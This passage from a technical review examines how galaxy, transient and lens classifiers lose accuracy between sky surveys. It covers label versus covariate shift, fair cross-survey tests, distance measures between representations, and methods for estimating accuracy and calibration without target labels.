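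The rank method has weaknesses too. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* applies it out to z = 0.15, assuming that galaxies have changed little over the corresponding 1.5 billion years. The method overcorrects votes on the "smooth or featured" question, making distant galaxies appear more featured than nearby ones. The team recommends using corrected votes only for whole populations, not individual galaxies. *Overlap Zoo Beta* (2026), a catalogue of about 800 overlapping galaxy pairs, repeats the warning about uncertainty. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) uses no correction because its galaxies span so wide a range of distances that real evolution would interfere, and because a fifth of them have no redshift estimate.

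Ye and colleagues nevertheless trained their network on votes corrected in this way. The correction uses distance, which the network is not given, so two galaxies that look the same in their images can have different corrected votes. The correction also depends on image quality, and *Galaxy Zoo 2* warns that corrections derived from ordinary SDSS images do not suit the deeper combined images. A network trained on corrected votes therefore learns a labelling rule that is partly specific to the source survey.

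### A fainter magnitude limit

When researchers lower the brightness limit of a sample but keep the same telescope and change nothing else, the result is covariate shift, even though the class proportions p(y) usually change too. Brightness is visible in the image, so a galaxy with a given image has the same probability of being a spiral as before. Label shift would require p(x | y) to stay the same, but it changes because the added spirals are fainter and often smaller than those in the old sample.

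Weighting the source images doesn't help here, because the source sample has no galaxies fainter than its own limit. The Bayes correction for class proportions doesn't help either, because the classifier wasn't trained on any faint spirals. Pure label shift arises when people select by class, for example by building a training set with equal numbers of each class.

Ye and colleagues matched the limits of their two samples. They caution that their method relies on the two populations being the same, and that with fainter galaxies it would have to separate features both surveys share from new ones.

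### Classes that only one survey has

If a class is absent from the source labels, p_S(y) is zero and the ratio p_T(y) / p_S(y) has no finite value. An ordinary classifier will still assign every object of that class to one of the classes it was trained on. Ćiprijanović and colleagues distinguish four cases by comparing the set of source classes, Y_S, with the set of target classes, Y_T.

| Type of adaptation | Classes | Example |
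|---|---|---|
| Closed | Y_S = Y_T | Both surveys contain spirals, ellipticals and mergers |
| Partial | Y_T is a smaller part of Y_S | The target sample contains no mergers |
| Open | Y_S is a smaller part of Y_T | The target sample also contains lenses, which the source labels lack |
| Universal | No assumption | Either survey may have classes of its own |

Methods that align whole distributions suit only the closed case. If a tenth of the target images belong to a new class, a perfect match with the source survey requires the network to place those images among the known classes. As Ćiprijanović and colleagues point out, researchers may not know in advance which case they have, because the target images are unlabelled.

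Whether adaptation is partial or closed can also depend on whether the labels describe the image or the galaxy. Suppose blur hid every weak bar in the target survey. If the labels describe the image, only the source survey would have a "weak bar" class, and adaptation would be partial. If they describe the galaxy, both surveys would still contain weakly barred galaxies, and adaptation would be closed.

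A class can also be missing from the labels but present in the images. For its deep HSC images, Galaxy Zoo added a question about bright clumps of young stars, which are more common in galaxies seen as they were earlier in the universe's history. An older catalogue without that question may list clumpy galaxies as "featured". Examining its images would not reveal the missing class, because only the labelling question has changed.

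### A real pair of surveys

*SIDDA* (Pandya, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes all its experiments as covariate shift, including one that transfers a classifier from SDSS to Legacy Surveys images, which Galaxy Zoo labelled under the name DESI. The SDSS galaxies reach magnitude 17 and redshift 0.25, with images in g, r and i. The DESI galaxies reach magnitude 19, about six times fainter, and redshift 0.4, with images in g, r and z. *SIDDA* acknowledges that the galaxy populations differ, as well as the noise and blur, so the classes may occur in different proportions. The experiment also treats barred and unbarred spirals as separate classes, even though the two Galaxy Zoo projects offered different answers to the bar question.

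Two features of the data bring the experiment closer to covariate shift. Volunteers labelled each survey from its own images, so the image reading applies to both surveys. The experiment also uses only galaxies with a clear class, leaving out the about 64% of the full collection whose votes were too divided to give one. The labels of these ambiguous galaxies are the most likely to change with the telescope or the question, and the experiment does not test how well a classifier handles them.

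## How to measure the accuracy lost between surveys

The measured loss of accuracy between two surveys depends partly on the test. For *DeepAstroUDA*, Ćiprijanović and colleagues trained a network on SDSS galaxies and found that its accuracy was 34 points lower on DECaLS images. Pandya and colleagues measured a loss of only 7 to 11 points between SDSS and the Legacy Surveys, which include DECaLS. The results differ partly because the *DeepAstroUDA* test included gravitational lenses, a class missing from the training labels, so an ordinary network would inevitably misclassify about a tenth of the images. Pandya and colleagues tested only classes in the training labels.

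### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses the same galaxies in both surveys, or samples matched in brightness, size and distance. It also needs labels of known origin, several training runs and separate results for each class.

Suppose a network classifies 95% of bright galaxies and 75% of faint ones correctly, whichever telescope took the images. If bright galaxies make up 80% of the source survey's test set but only 40% of the target survey's, accuracy falls from 91% to 83%, even though the change of telescope had no effect. Testing on the same galaxies in both surveys removes this problem, provided that none of them was in the training set. These matched galaxies usually come from a small area that both surveys covered, so there may be few of them.

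Labels made from the sharper survey's images can exaggerate the loss, as in the BASS/MzLS test. The choice of objects to label also affects the measured accuracy. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that separates real transients (objects that appear or change in brightness, such as supernovae) from image artefacts. To get reliable labels, they cut 3.7 million candidates down to 342, mainly by requiring detections on at least six nights, and inspected those by eye. Just over half of the detections in the final test set are real, whereas most detections in the survey are artefacts. They deliberately chose clear cases, so a good score on this set is only weak evidence that the classifier works on faint or brief events.

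Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same images produce different networks. In *Transfer learning for transient search with small-field optical survey telescopes*, Pranshu, Misra and colleagues (2026) took a transient classifier trained on the Zwicky Transient Facility, a large survey in California, and retrained it on 747 images from the International Liquid Mirror Telescope (ILMT) in India. Their chosen network was 97.3% accurate, 6.8 points higher than the 90.5% of a network trained on the ILMT images alone. When they trained 20 networks of each kind, the average accuracies were 95.6% and 91.8%, a gain of 3.8 points.

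The same experiment shows why results for each class matter. The table gives results on ILMT images for the three networks the team examined in detail.

| Training images | Real transients found (of 269) | Artefacts accepted as real (of 334) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTF only | 224 | 6 | 91.5% |
| ILMT only | 247 | 35 | 90.5% |
| ZTF, then ILMT | 264 | 11 | 97.3% |

The ZTF network and the ILMT-only network have almost the same accuracy but make different errors. The ZTF network missed 17% of the real transients and accepted very few artefacts, while the ILMT-only network missed 8% and accepted about six times as many artefacts. The real objects in this test were asteroids and variable stars, so the results do not measure recall for supernovae.

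### Changing only the noise

Two real surveys differ in many ways at once, so researchers also use simulated images, where they can change one thing at a time. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) used 14,312 spirals, 8,151 ellipticals and 2,542 mergers from IllustrisTNG100, a simulation of galaxy formation. They simulated how Rubin/LSST would record each galaxy after one year and after ten years of observing. Both sets used the same galaxies and processing steps, so only the exposure time differed.

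The labels came from two measurements in the simulation's catalogue, not from volunteers. The Gini coefficient G describes how unevenly a galaxy's light is spread over the pixels. M₂₀, which is usually negative, is higher when the brightest fifth of the light lies farther from the centre. A galaxy counted as a merger if G > −0.14 M₂₀ + 0.33. Of the rest, those with G > 0.14 M₂₀ + 0.80 counted as ellipticals and the others as spirals. Each galaxy had the same label at both noise levels.

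The team trained two networks on the ten-year images. ResNet18, a standard design with 11.2 million weights, classified 72% of the ten-year test images correctly but only 43% of the one-year images. A simpler network with 1.2 million weights fell from 70% to 48%. In a sample of 250 galaxies, ResNet18 classified 88% of the noisy images as mergers. Mergers made up 36% of the data, so labeling every image a merger would have given 36% accuracy.

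When the team added unlabelled one-year images to the training and aligned the representations, ResNet18 reached 66% accuracy on the one-year test images. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, which shows that the noisy images still contained much of the information needed to classify the galaxies. Training cannot recover the accuracy lost when blur has erased a galaxy's bar.

The experiment had two weaknesses. The team used only one random seed, so the figures do not show how much the accuracy loss varies between training runs. To balance the classes, they made flipped and rotated copies of the mergers, 12,710 images in all, before randomly splitting the data. Almost every merger in the test set therefore had a copy in the training set, which probably inflated the scores.

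For *DeepAstroUDA*, Ćiprijanović and colleagues used the same simulated images with a larger network and five training runs. When they trained on ten-year images, average accuracy fell from 64% on ten-year images to 36% on the noisier one-year images. When they trained on one-year images, it fell from 61% on one-year images to 33% on ten-year images, so testing on cleaner images did not prevent a loss.

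However, these later figures do not isolate the effect of noise, because the training labels now covered only spirals and ellipticals, while the target images also included mergers. If mergers again made up 36% of the target images, a network that correctly classified 64% of the other galaxies would score about 41% without any change in noise. Noise would then account for only about 5 of the 28 percentage points lost.

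The results also varied widely between runs, by ±22 points on the ten-year images and ±11 on the one-year images. The reported target accuracy for training on noisy images and testing on clean ones is 33 ± 48%. The standard deviation of five accuracies with that average cannot exceed about 47%, so the 48% is either a mistake or some other measure of spread.

Pandya and colleagues tested noise and blur separately on pictures of handwritten digits over photographic backgrounds. Across three training runs, an ordinary network scored 95.6% on unaltered pictures, 68.3% with strong noise and 75.0% with blur. The averages for the altered pictures were uncertain by less than 3 points. The amounts of noise and blur were arbitrary, so the results don't show which causes a greater loss of accuracy between real surveys.

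### Changing a single pixel

*DeepAdversaries* also tested how changing one pixel affects a network's output, as a stand-in for cosmic rays, dead pixels and compression errors. In each of up to 80 rounds, a search program tried altered pixels, kept those that most increased the network's score for a wrong class, and generated new candidates from them. The program found a one-pixel change that altered ResNet18's classification for at least 136 of 150 images (91%).

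Real faults would mislead the network far less often, because they occur at random, while the program searched for the most damaging pixel and value. The result is evidence that most images contain at least one such pixel, but not that such pixels are common. Even so, the altered pixel had a large effect on the representation, moving it by an average distance of 16.8 across the 136 images, compared with 20.2 for the change from ten years of exposure to one.

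### Features peculiar to one dataset

*DeepAdversaries* favours the explanation that networks rely on "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the label in the training images but stop predicting it when the images change slightly. Networks can learn these features because training uses any pattern that reduces the loss on the source survey. For example, a network might separate spirals from ellipticals by very faint light around the disc, then fail on a survey where noise hides that light.

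The one-pixel result supports this explanation, since no single pixel should determine whether a galaxy is classified as a spiral. The improvement from alignment also supports it, because the same network design with the same labels performed much better on noisy images once training favoured features common to both sets.

Pandya and colleagues used networks designed to give the same answer when an image is rotated or mirrored, so the networks cannot rely on features that depend on orientation. In the noisy-digit test, increasing the number of built-in rotations from one to eight raised accuracy on the noisy target pictures from 63.7% to 71.7%, but only from 96.0% to 97.4% on the source pictures.

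A network's internal representation can also retain differences between surveys. *Toward a Survey-Agnostic Representation for Strong Gravitational Lensing* (2026) describes a network that sharpens and measures simulated lenses as five surveys would record them. Differences between surveys accounted for 61% of the variance in the network's input but only 4% in its final representation, where ground-based and space-based surveys still formed separate groups. The network was not a classifier, so the result does not show whether the remaining 4% would cause wrong labels.

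None of these experiments shows which features fail. The many false mergers in *DeepAdversaries* could have a simpler cause, because noise makes smooth galaxies look irregular, and an irregular shape is a real sign of a merger. A network could therefore make these errors while using much the same evidence as an astronomer.

### Real transients and image artefacts

To find transients, software subtracts an older reference image from a new one and looks for anything left over. Most of what remains is artefacts from misaligned images, mismatched blur, cosmic rays or faulty pixels. These artefacts depend on the camera and the pipeline, so a classifier trained on one survey may not recognise another survey's artefacts.

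*Domain Adaptation via Minimax Entropy for Real/Bogus Classification of Astronomical Alerts* (Cabrera-Vives, Bolivar and colleagues, 2023) compares networks of the same kind, each trained on one of four surveys and tested on all four. The surveys are DES, ZTF, HiTS (a supernova search with the same camera as DES) and ATLAS (which looks for asteroids that could hit the Earth). The table gives balanced accuracy over ten random divisions of the data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for real objects and the recall for artefacts, so guessing would score 50%.

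| Trained on | Tested on HiTS | Tested on DES | Tested on ATLAS | Tested on ZTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTS | 98.3% | 81.1% | 62.6% | 54.8% |
| DES | 94.5% | 95.5% | 70.3% | 60.6% |
| ATLAS | 77.7% | 69.7% | 96.7% | 50.2% |
| ZTF | 76.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% | 94.5% |

Comparing networks on the same target images removes differences in difficulty between test sets. On HiTS, the DES network scored 94.5% and a network trained on HiTS scored 98.3%, a loss of 3.8 points. The DES network scored 95.5% on DES, so comparing its own two scores gives a loss of only one point. That understates the loss because the HiTS images are easier, as the HiTS network's 98.3% shows. Comparing networks requires enough target labels to train a good one. For example, the ILMT-only network, with 747 images, did slightly worse than the one from ZTF.

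The large losses in the table come from differences in what counts as "real" in each survey as well as from differences between telescopes. In HiTS and DES, the real examples are simulated. In ATLAS, they are all asteroids, and more than half appear as streaks. A network trained on simulated supernovae has had no examples of streaks to learn from. In ZTF, they are mostly variable stars, active galaxies and asteroids, and only 3% are supernovae.

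The researchers also cropped every image to 21 by 21 pixels without matching the pixel scales. Each crop covers 21 arcseconds of sky in ZTF but only 5.5 in DES, so a blur of the same angular size spans about four times as many pixels in DES. Pranshu and colleagues converted the ILMT images to ZTF's pixel scale first, which may be one reason their ZTF network kept an accuracy above 90%.

### Rare objects and gravitational lenses

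As in the Euclid search, lenses are so rare that precision depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If a fraction π of the objects are lenses, and a network has recall r and flags a fraction f of the non-lenses by mistake, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table is for a network that finds 90% of the lenses in a sample of a million galaxies, 1,000 of which are lenses. It shows what happens if the network's false-positive rate f rises from 0.1% to 1% on a new survey.

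| | f = 0.1% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses found | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 47% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.0% | 94.5% |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy hardly change, but astronomers would have to inspect about twelve candidates for each lens instead of two. They can also overlook the problem if the test set is small. With 1,000 lenses and 1,000 non-lenses, they would expect 1 false alarm in the first case and 10 in the second, and precision is about 99% or higher in both. *Reducing False Positives in Strong-Lens Searches with Generalized-Mean Consensus of Machine-Learning Ensembles* (2026) calculates that a false-positive rate of 1.8% would produce about 18 million false candidates among a billion galaxies.

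Precision also depends on how far down the ranked list astronomers look. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (2025) reports that the best network in the search of Euclid's early release ranked a million objects. The top 1,000 contained 163 sure or probable lenses, a precision of 16%, while the top 20,000 contained 406, a precision of 2%. The network was a version of Zoobot fine-tuned to find lenses, so these figures do not measure how well a classifier transfers without new training.

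Recall is harder to measure, because researchers usually inspect only objects with high scores. *Does Machine Learning Work?* (González, Collett and colleagues, 2025) cites a check in which volunteers inspected 40,000 randomly chosen Euclid images with lower scores. The Euclid team used the results to estimate that the search had missed 0.79 lenses per thousand such objects. At that rate, a million objects would contain about 790 missed lenses, more than the 497 sure and probable lenses the search found.

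Before Euclid, astronomers had confirmed fewer than 1,000 strong lenses, too few to train most networks, so most tests of lens finders measure how networks trained on simulated lenses perform on real images. In *Domain adaptation in application to gravitational lens finding*, Parul, Gleyzer and colleagues (2024) applied such networks to HSC and reported that spiral galaxies were common false positives because their arms resemble lensed arcs. *LUMA* (2026) tested a simulation-trained network on KiDS and cautions that simulations only partly reproduce the varying blur, overlapping objects and backgrounds of real images.

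Different teams had used three networks to search DES for lenses, but their published results were not comparable because the searches covered 7.9 million, 18.7 million and 236 million objects. González and colleagues made a fairer comparison using the roughly 750,000 objects common to all three searches. These included 1,651 lens candidates from earlier publications, which experts graded again. Of the candidates that the experts rated as moderately or highly convincing, the networks recovered 31%, 52% and 70% individually and 82% together. This count excludes lenses that nobody had reported, so the true recall is probably lower.

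The best network had an F1 score of 0.54, which requires a precision of at least 37%. But *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery* (2026) cites a comparison on DES in which no single network had a precision above 2.4%. The two figures must refer to different score cut-offs or different sets of objects, and both are hard to interpret without knowing which cut-offs and objects were used.

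The best of the three networks was trained on the least realistic simulations, in which the lensed galaxies were two magnitudes too bright. But its developers had tested it on real DES images during training and added examples of the objects it confused with lenses, such as ring galaxies and spirals. It was also by far the largest network and had been pretrained on 14 million everyday images, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Enhancing deep-learning models* (2026) varied such choices separately on Euclid data and found that the selection of non-lens examples strongly affected performance. Training on JPEG-compressed copies of the images also gave lower precision than training on the uncompressed versions, including at high recall.

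## Measuring the shift when the new survey has no labels

Without labels from the new survey, astronomers cannot count a classifier's errors on its images, but they can run the classifier on images from both surveys and compare the representations it produces. In the formulas, μ is the distribution of the source representations z, and ν is the distribution of the target representations z*.

### Distances between representations

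Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of pairs within each survey with the similarity of pairs that combine both surveys:

MMD(μ, ν) = √( E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(z*, z*′)] − 2 E[k(z, z*)] )

E is an average over random pairs, and the kernel k measures how similar two representations are. The usual choice is Gaussian, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ε²), which equals 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 when they are much farther apart than ε. With this kernel and enough images, MMD can detect any difference between two distributions, but a poor choice of ε makes it insensitive. With the simplest kernel, the product a · b, MMD detects only a difference between the distributions' averages. Pandya and colleagues warn that MMD can be biased in small samples and often works poorly when representations contain many numbers.

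The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of earth. A transport plan γ lists how much earth γᵢⱼ to move from each source representation zᵢ to each target representation z*ⱼ:

W(μ, ν) = min over γ of Σ γᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − z*ⱼ‖

If every representation shifts by the same amount, W equals that amount. Finding the best plan is slow for large samples, so researchers usually add a term that favours plans spread over many pairs. The standard form subtracts the plan's entropy H:

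OT_σ(μ, ν) = min over γ of [ Σ γᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − z*ⱼ‖ − σ H(γ) ], with H(γ) = −Σ γᵢⱼ log γᵢⱼ

*Sinkhorn Distances* (2013) shows that a computer can then find the plan with little computation, by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table until their totals match the two distributions. The paper on SIDDA, Pandya and colleagues' method, has +σH(γ) instead, which is wrong because it would favour concentrated plans. *A Transportation Lᵖ Distance for Signal Analysis* (2016) defines H the same way and subtracts it. Pandya and colleagues computed the distance with an existing software library, so the misprint probably did not affect their results.

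The entropy term has a side effect. Suppose that both surveys have half their representations at 0 and half at 1. The cheapest plan moves nothing, but with σ = 1 the regularised plan swaps 27% of the earth between the two places, and OT_σ is about −1.0 instead of 0. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting each distribution's cost against itself:

S_σ(μ, ν) = OT_σ(μ, ν) − ½ OT_σ(μ, μ) − ½ OT_σ(ν, ν)

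It approaches the Wasserstein cost as σ shrinks and a form of MMD as σ grows.

The Jensen-Shannon distance measures overlap. If p and q are the densities of μ and ν, and t = (p + q) / 2 is their average, then

D_JS = ½ ∫ p log(p / t) dz + ½ ∫ q log(q / t) dz,

and the distance is √D_JS. It is 0 for identical distributions and √(ln 2), or 0.83, for distributions that do not overlap at all. The formula needs the densities themselves, which are hard to estimate when a representation has hundreds of entries.

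The Fréchet distance uses only the averages m and the covariance matrices C, which describe how the entries vary together:

F = ‖m_S − m_T‖² + Tr( C_S + C_T − 2 (C_S C_T)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. F is easy to compute, but it compares only averages and covariances. If these match, F = 0 even when one distribution has two separate clumps and the other has a single broad one.

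### A classifier that tells the surveys apart

Researchers can also train a second classifier to say which survey an image came from. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the procedure: label the source representations 0 and the target representations 1, train this domain classifier on part of the data, and measure its error rate e on the rest. The proxy A-distance is

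d_A = 2(1 − 2e).

An error of 10% gives a d_A of 2(1 − 2 × 0.1) = 1.6, and an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives 0.

The two samples should be the same size. If nine tenths of the images come from one survey, a domain classifier that always picks that survey has an error of 10%, so the formula gives 1.6 even if the surveys are identical. The result also depends on the choice of domain classifier, since a simple one may miss a difference that a larger one finds. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) notes that no natural cut-off separates "similar" from "dissimilar".

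The table compares the five measures in an invented case where the representation is a single number. The source values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the target values follow the same distribution shifted by a constant.

| Measure | Shift of 1 | Shift of 4 | Shift of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD (Gaussian kernel, ε = 1) | 0.42 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 4 | 8 |
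| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fréchet distance | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| Proxy A-distance (best possible classifier) | 0.77 | 1.91 | 2.00 |

MMD, the Jensen-Shannon distance and the proxy A-distance hardly change between shifts of 4 and 8, because the two distributions barely overlap in either case. Only the Wasserstein and Fréchet distances show that the second shift is twice as large. Alignment methods also use several of these distances as training losses.

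### Why a small distance does not guarantee accuracy

Suppose a network represents every smooth galaxy in the source survey as −1 and every featured one as +1, but does the reverse in the target survey. If each survey has equal numbers of smooth and featured galaxies, the two sets of representations have the same distribution. All five distances are therefore 0, even though the classifier gets every target galaxy wrong.

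A large distance between two surveys' representations does not prove that the classifier fails on the new survey. The coarser noise of one survey might change only entries that do not affect the galaxy classifier's scores. A domain classifier could then separate the surveys perfectly while the galaxy classifier's answers stayed the same.

Pandya and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the target loss is at least the source loss minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. This limits only how low the target loss can be. If the source loss is 0.5 and the distance is 0, the bound would allow a target loss of 0.5 or 5.

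In *From Simulations to Surveys*, Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify galaxies as elliptical, spiral or irregular, using 3,232 simulated galaxies for training and 6,416 SDSS galaxies for testing. They compared the representations of the two sets using the AUC of a domain classifier, which is the chance that it gives a random target (SDSS) image a higher "target" score than a random source (simulated) image. The AUC was 1.00 without alignment and about 0.51 with it, so alignment made the two sets almost indistinguishable. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 87.3%, but macro-F1 reached only 0.626, so the network must still have done badly on at least one class. They name the rare irregulars as a class to improve.

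Two-dimensional plots of representations have similar limits. The networks of Pandya and colleagues compute 256 numbers per image, so a plot discards most of the information. Two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each image close to its nearest neighbours. A clump of target images with no source images nearby is therefore a useful warning, but the width of the gap is a poor measure of how much the images differ. A third method, isomap, preserves large-scale distances better by adding up short steps between neighbours. Two sets that overlap in any of these plots may still be far apart in the discarded dimensions. Swapped classes also don't show up unless someone colours the target points by their true labels.

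### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no method can estimate accuracy on the target data for every classifier without an assumption about the shift that determines p_T(y | x), the probability of each label given a target image. Two common assumptions can give different accuracy estimates from the same images.

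In an invented example, a classifier labels a galaxy "smooth" if its representation falls in region A and "featured" if in region B. In the source survey, half the galaxies are smooth. Region A contains 90% of the smooth galaxies and 40% of the featured ones, so accuracy is 75%. In the target survey, the share of galaxies in region A drops from 65% to 50%. Under covariate shift, the classifier is still right for 69% of galaxies in A and 86% in B, so target accuracy is 77%. Under label shift, the drop means only 20% of target galaxies are smooth, so target accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%. More unlabelled images would not show which of the two figures is right.

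*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels. The list should include the right label for, say, 90% of the galaxies in every class. Without an assumption that links the surveys, even unlimited unlabelled target images are not enough to determine how long the lists need to be. The paper's procedure can set useful limits with target labels, but it needs at least 53 labels per class for six classes and 95% confidence.

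Practical methods therefore rely on assumptions, often unstated. The simplest estimates accuracy as the classifier's average confidence, where confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. Another starts from the accuracy on the source survey and subtracts the drop in average confidence between surveys. Garg and colleagues propose a confidence threshold instead. If source accuracy is 90%, they find the confidence that 90% of held-back source images exceed, perhaps 0.70. If 78% of target images exceed 0.70, they estimate target accuracy at 78%.

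A fourth method trains two networks on the same images with different random starts and uses the rate at which they disagree on target images as its estimate of the error rate. The table shows how far off each estimate was on average, in percentage points, in the tests by Garg and colleagues, none of which used galaxies. The threshold column uses a score based on all the class probabilities, not only the highest.

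| Test images | Average confidence | Drop in confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, collected anew | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The threshold method did best in all four tests, but every method became much less accurate when the test images contained new subgroups of the known classes. A deeper survey may pose the same problem, because it adds fainter and more distant galaxies.

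Disagreement between networks underestimates their error when they share a mistake. One network in *DeepAdversaries* called 88% of a noisy sample mergers, and its accuracy on noisy images was 43%. If a second network had also called 88% of that sample mergers, the two would have agreed on at least 76% of the images, far above the first network's accuracy.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) takes many pairs of networks and plots how often each pair agrees on the target data against how often it agrees on the source data. When the points fall on a straight line, the networks' accuracies usually fall on nearly the same line, which can then be used to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. The paper does not claim that this pattern always holds. Researchers can check whether the agreement points form a line without target labels, but they need those labels to check whether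 the accuracies follow it.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) describes an error estimate based on the Wasserstein distance between the source labels and the classifier's predicted probabilities on the target data. If the new survey simply contains more spirals, this estimate can count the change as error.

More recent methods try to correct biases in the classifier's output. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class, which also lets them estimate F1. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the classifier's output with that of a large general-purpose model, because a classifier's own biases grow under shift. But *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*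 (2026) notes that such estimates commonly assume that p(y | x) is unchanged. Two sky surveys usually differ in both population and data quality, and the same paper notes that most research has not covered changes in both at once.

### Calibration

Average confidence equals accuracy only if the classifier is well calibrated on the target survey. To measure calibration, researchers sort images into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

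ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b, and N is the total number of images. If a classifier labels 100 galaxies with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and labels another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0, or 0.05. The Brier score averages the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct, the Brier score is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.047.

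Both measures need labels, and both can change between surveys. In the experiment by Pandya and colleagues, an ordinary network had an ECE of 0.283 on SDSS and 0.324 on the Legacy Surveys. Its SDSS accuracy was 81.5%, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.185. The network must therefore have been underconfident on some SDSS galaxies, and its average confidence would have been a poor guide to its accuracy even on SDSS.

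### Flagging unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection gives each image a novelty score and flags those above a threshold. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) tested it on DECaLS galaxies, with 18,382 training images in nine classes. They compared three versions of one network. The first had an ordinary final stage. The second, called IsoMaxPlus, learned a central point c for each class and turned distances from the representation z into probabilities:

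p(class k) = exp(−‖z − c_k‖) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − c_j‖)

An image far from every central point counts as unfamiliar. The third version also switched off random parts of the network and averaged its outputs over 50 runs.

Average accuracy over six training runs was 97.5% for the ordinary network and 98.4% for the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.0095 to 0.0026 with IsoMaxPlus and to 0.0033 with the repeated runs.

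The unfamiliar images were of 15,006 galaxies from four classes left out of training, including mergers and irregulars. According to the abstract, IsoMaxPlus increased the share of unfamiliar images rejected by nearly 90%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. The paper doesn't give the shares, so the rise could be from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

The images may also have made the task easier. Prakash and colleagues chose the pixel scale of each cutout partly by class, using 0.16 arcseconds per pixel for barred galaxies and 0.06 for moderately elongated smooth ones. The typical DECaLS blur therefore spans about 7 pixels for the barred galaxies and 20 for the smooth ones, so the network could have used blur to tell the two classes apart. Prakash and colleagues also kept mostly galaxies on which volunteers strongly agreed.

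All the unfamiliar galaxies came from DECaLS too, so the experiment does not show how the method would respond to images from another telescope. It might flag every image from a noisier survey, including those that the network classifies correctly. It could also miss serious errors, because a barred galaxy whose bar has been blurred out looks like an ordinary unbarred one.

### Indirect validation with warped galaxies

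Astronomers sometimes test a classifier by checking whether the galaxies it selects have the expected properties. Suguna and Banerjee (2026), in *Identifying Warped Galaxies in Pan-STARRS and Euclid using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, did this for warped galaxies, whose discs, seen edge-on, bend at the outer ends. They fine-tuned Zoobot on 1,000 images, half of them of warped galaxies, from Pan-STARRS, a survey with a 1.8-metre telescope in Hawaii. To label the images, they used a program to measure the angle of the bend, with 0.5 degrees as the dividing line, and then inspected the images by eye. The classifier averaged 83% accuracy on held-back Pan-STARRS images.

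They then applied their best network to 3,226 edge-on galaxies from Euclid, whose images are sharper and deeper, without any Euclid labels for warps. With a probability of at least 85%, it classified 1,209 as warped and 1,025 as unwarped. Together these make up 69% of the Euclid sample, compared with 61% for Pan-STARRS in the paper's table, although the paper's text gives a lower count for Pan-STARRS. The higher share for Euclid could mean that the network is more accurate there, but it could equally mean that the network is overconfident.

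The two surveys agree on one property and differ on others.

| Property of the warped galaxies, compared with unwarped ones | Pan-STARRS | Euclid |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of short to long axis | lower | lower |
| Star formation | higher, per unit of stellar mass | lower, in total |
| Stellar mass | slightly higher | no significant difference |

Suguna and Banerjee conclude that the trends are consistent across the surveys, but only the axis ratio supports this. The star-formation measures differ, but that does not easily explain why the star-formation trend reverses. Warped galaxies were at least as massive as unwarped ones in both samples, so a higher rate per unit of mass should also mean a higher total. The reversal could come from classification errors or from real differences between the two galaxy samples, and nobody can tell which without labels.

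Even the agreement on axis ratio is weak evidence. Warped galaxies in Pan-STARRS looked thinner, so the network may have learned to use thinness as a sign of warping. It would then select thin galaxies in Euclid too, and the trend would reappear whether or not those galaxies were warped.

A shared trend is also weak evidence of the error rate. If a property differs by Δ between truly warped and unwarped galaxies, the two groups are equally large, and the classifier makes errors at random with accuracy a, then the selected groups differ by (2a − 1)Δ. This is 0.66Δ at 83% accuracy and 0.40Δ at 70%. With more than 1,000 galaxies in each group, a true difference of half a standard deviation would be easy to detect at either accuracy. The agreement is evidence that the network's choices on Euclid are not random, but it cannot show that they are 83% accurate.

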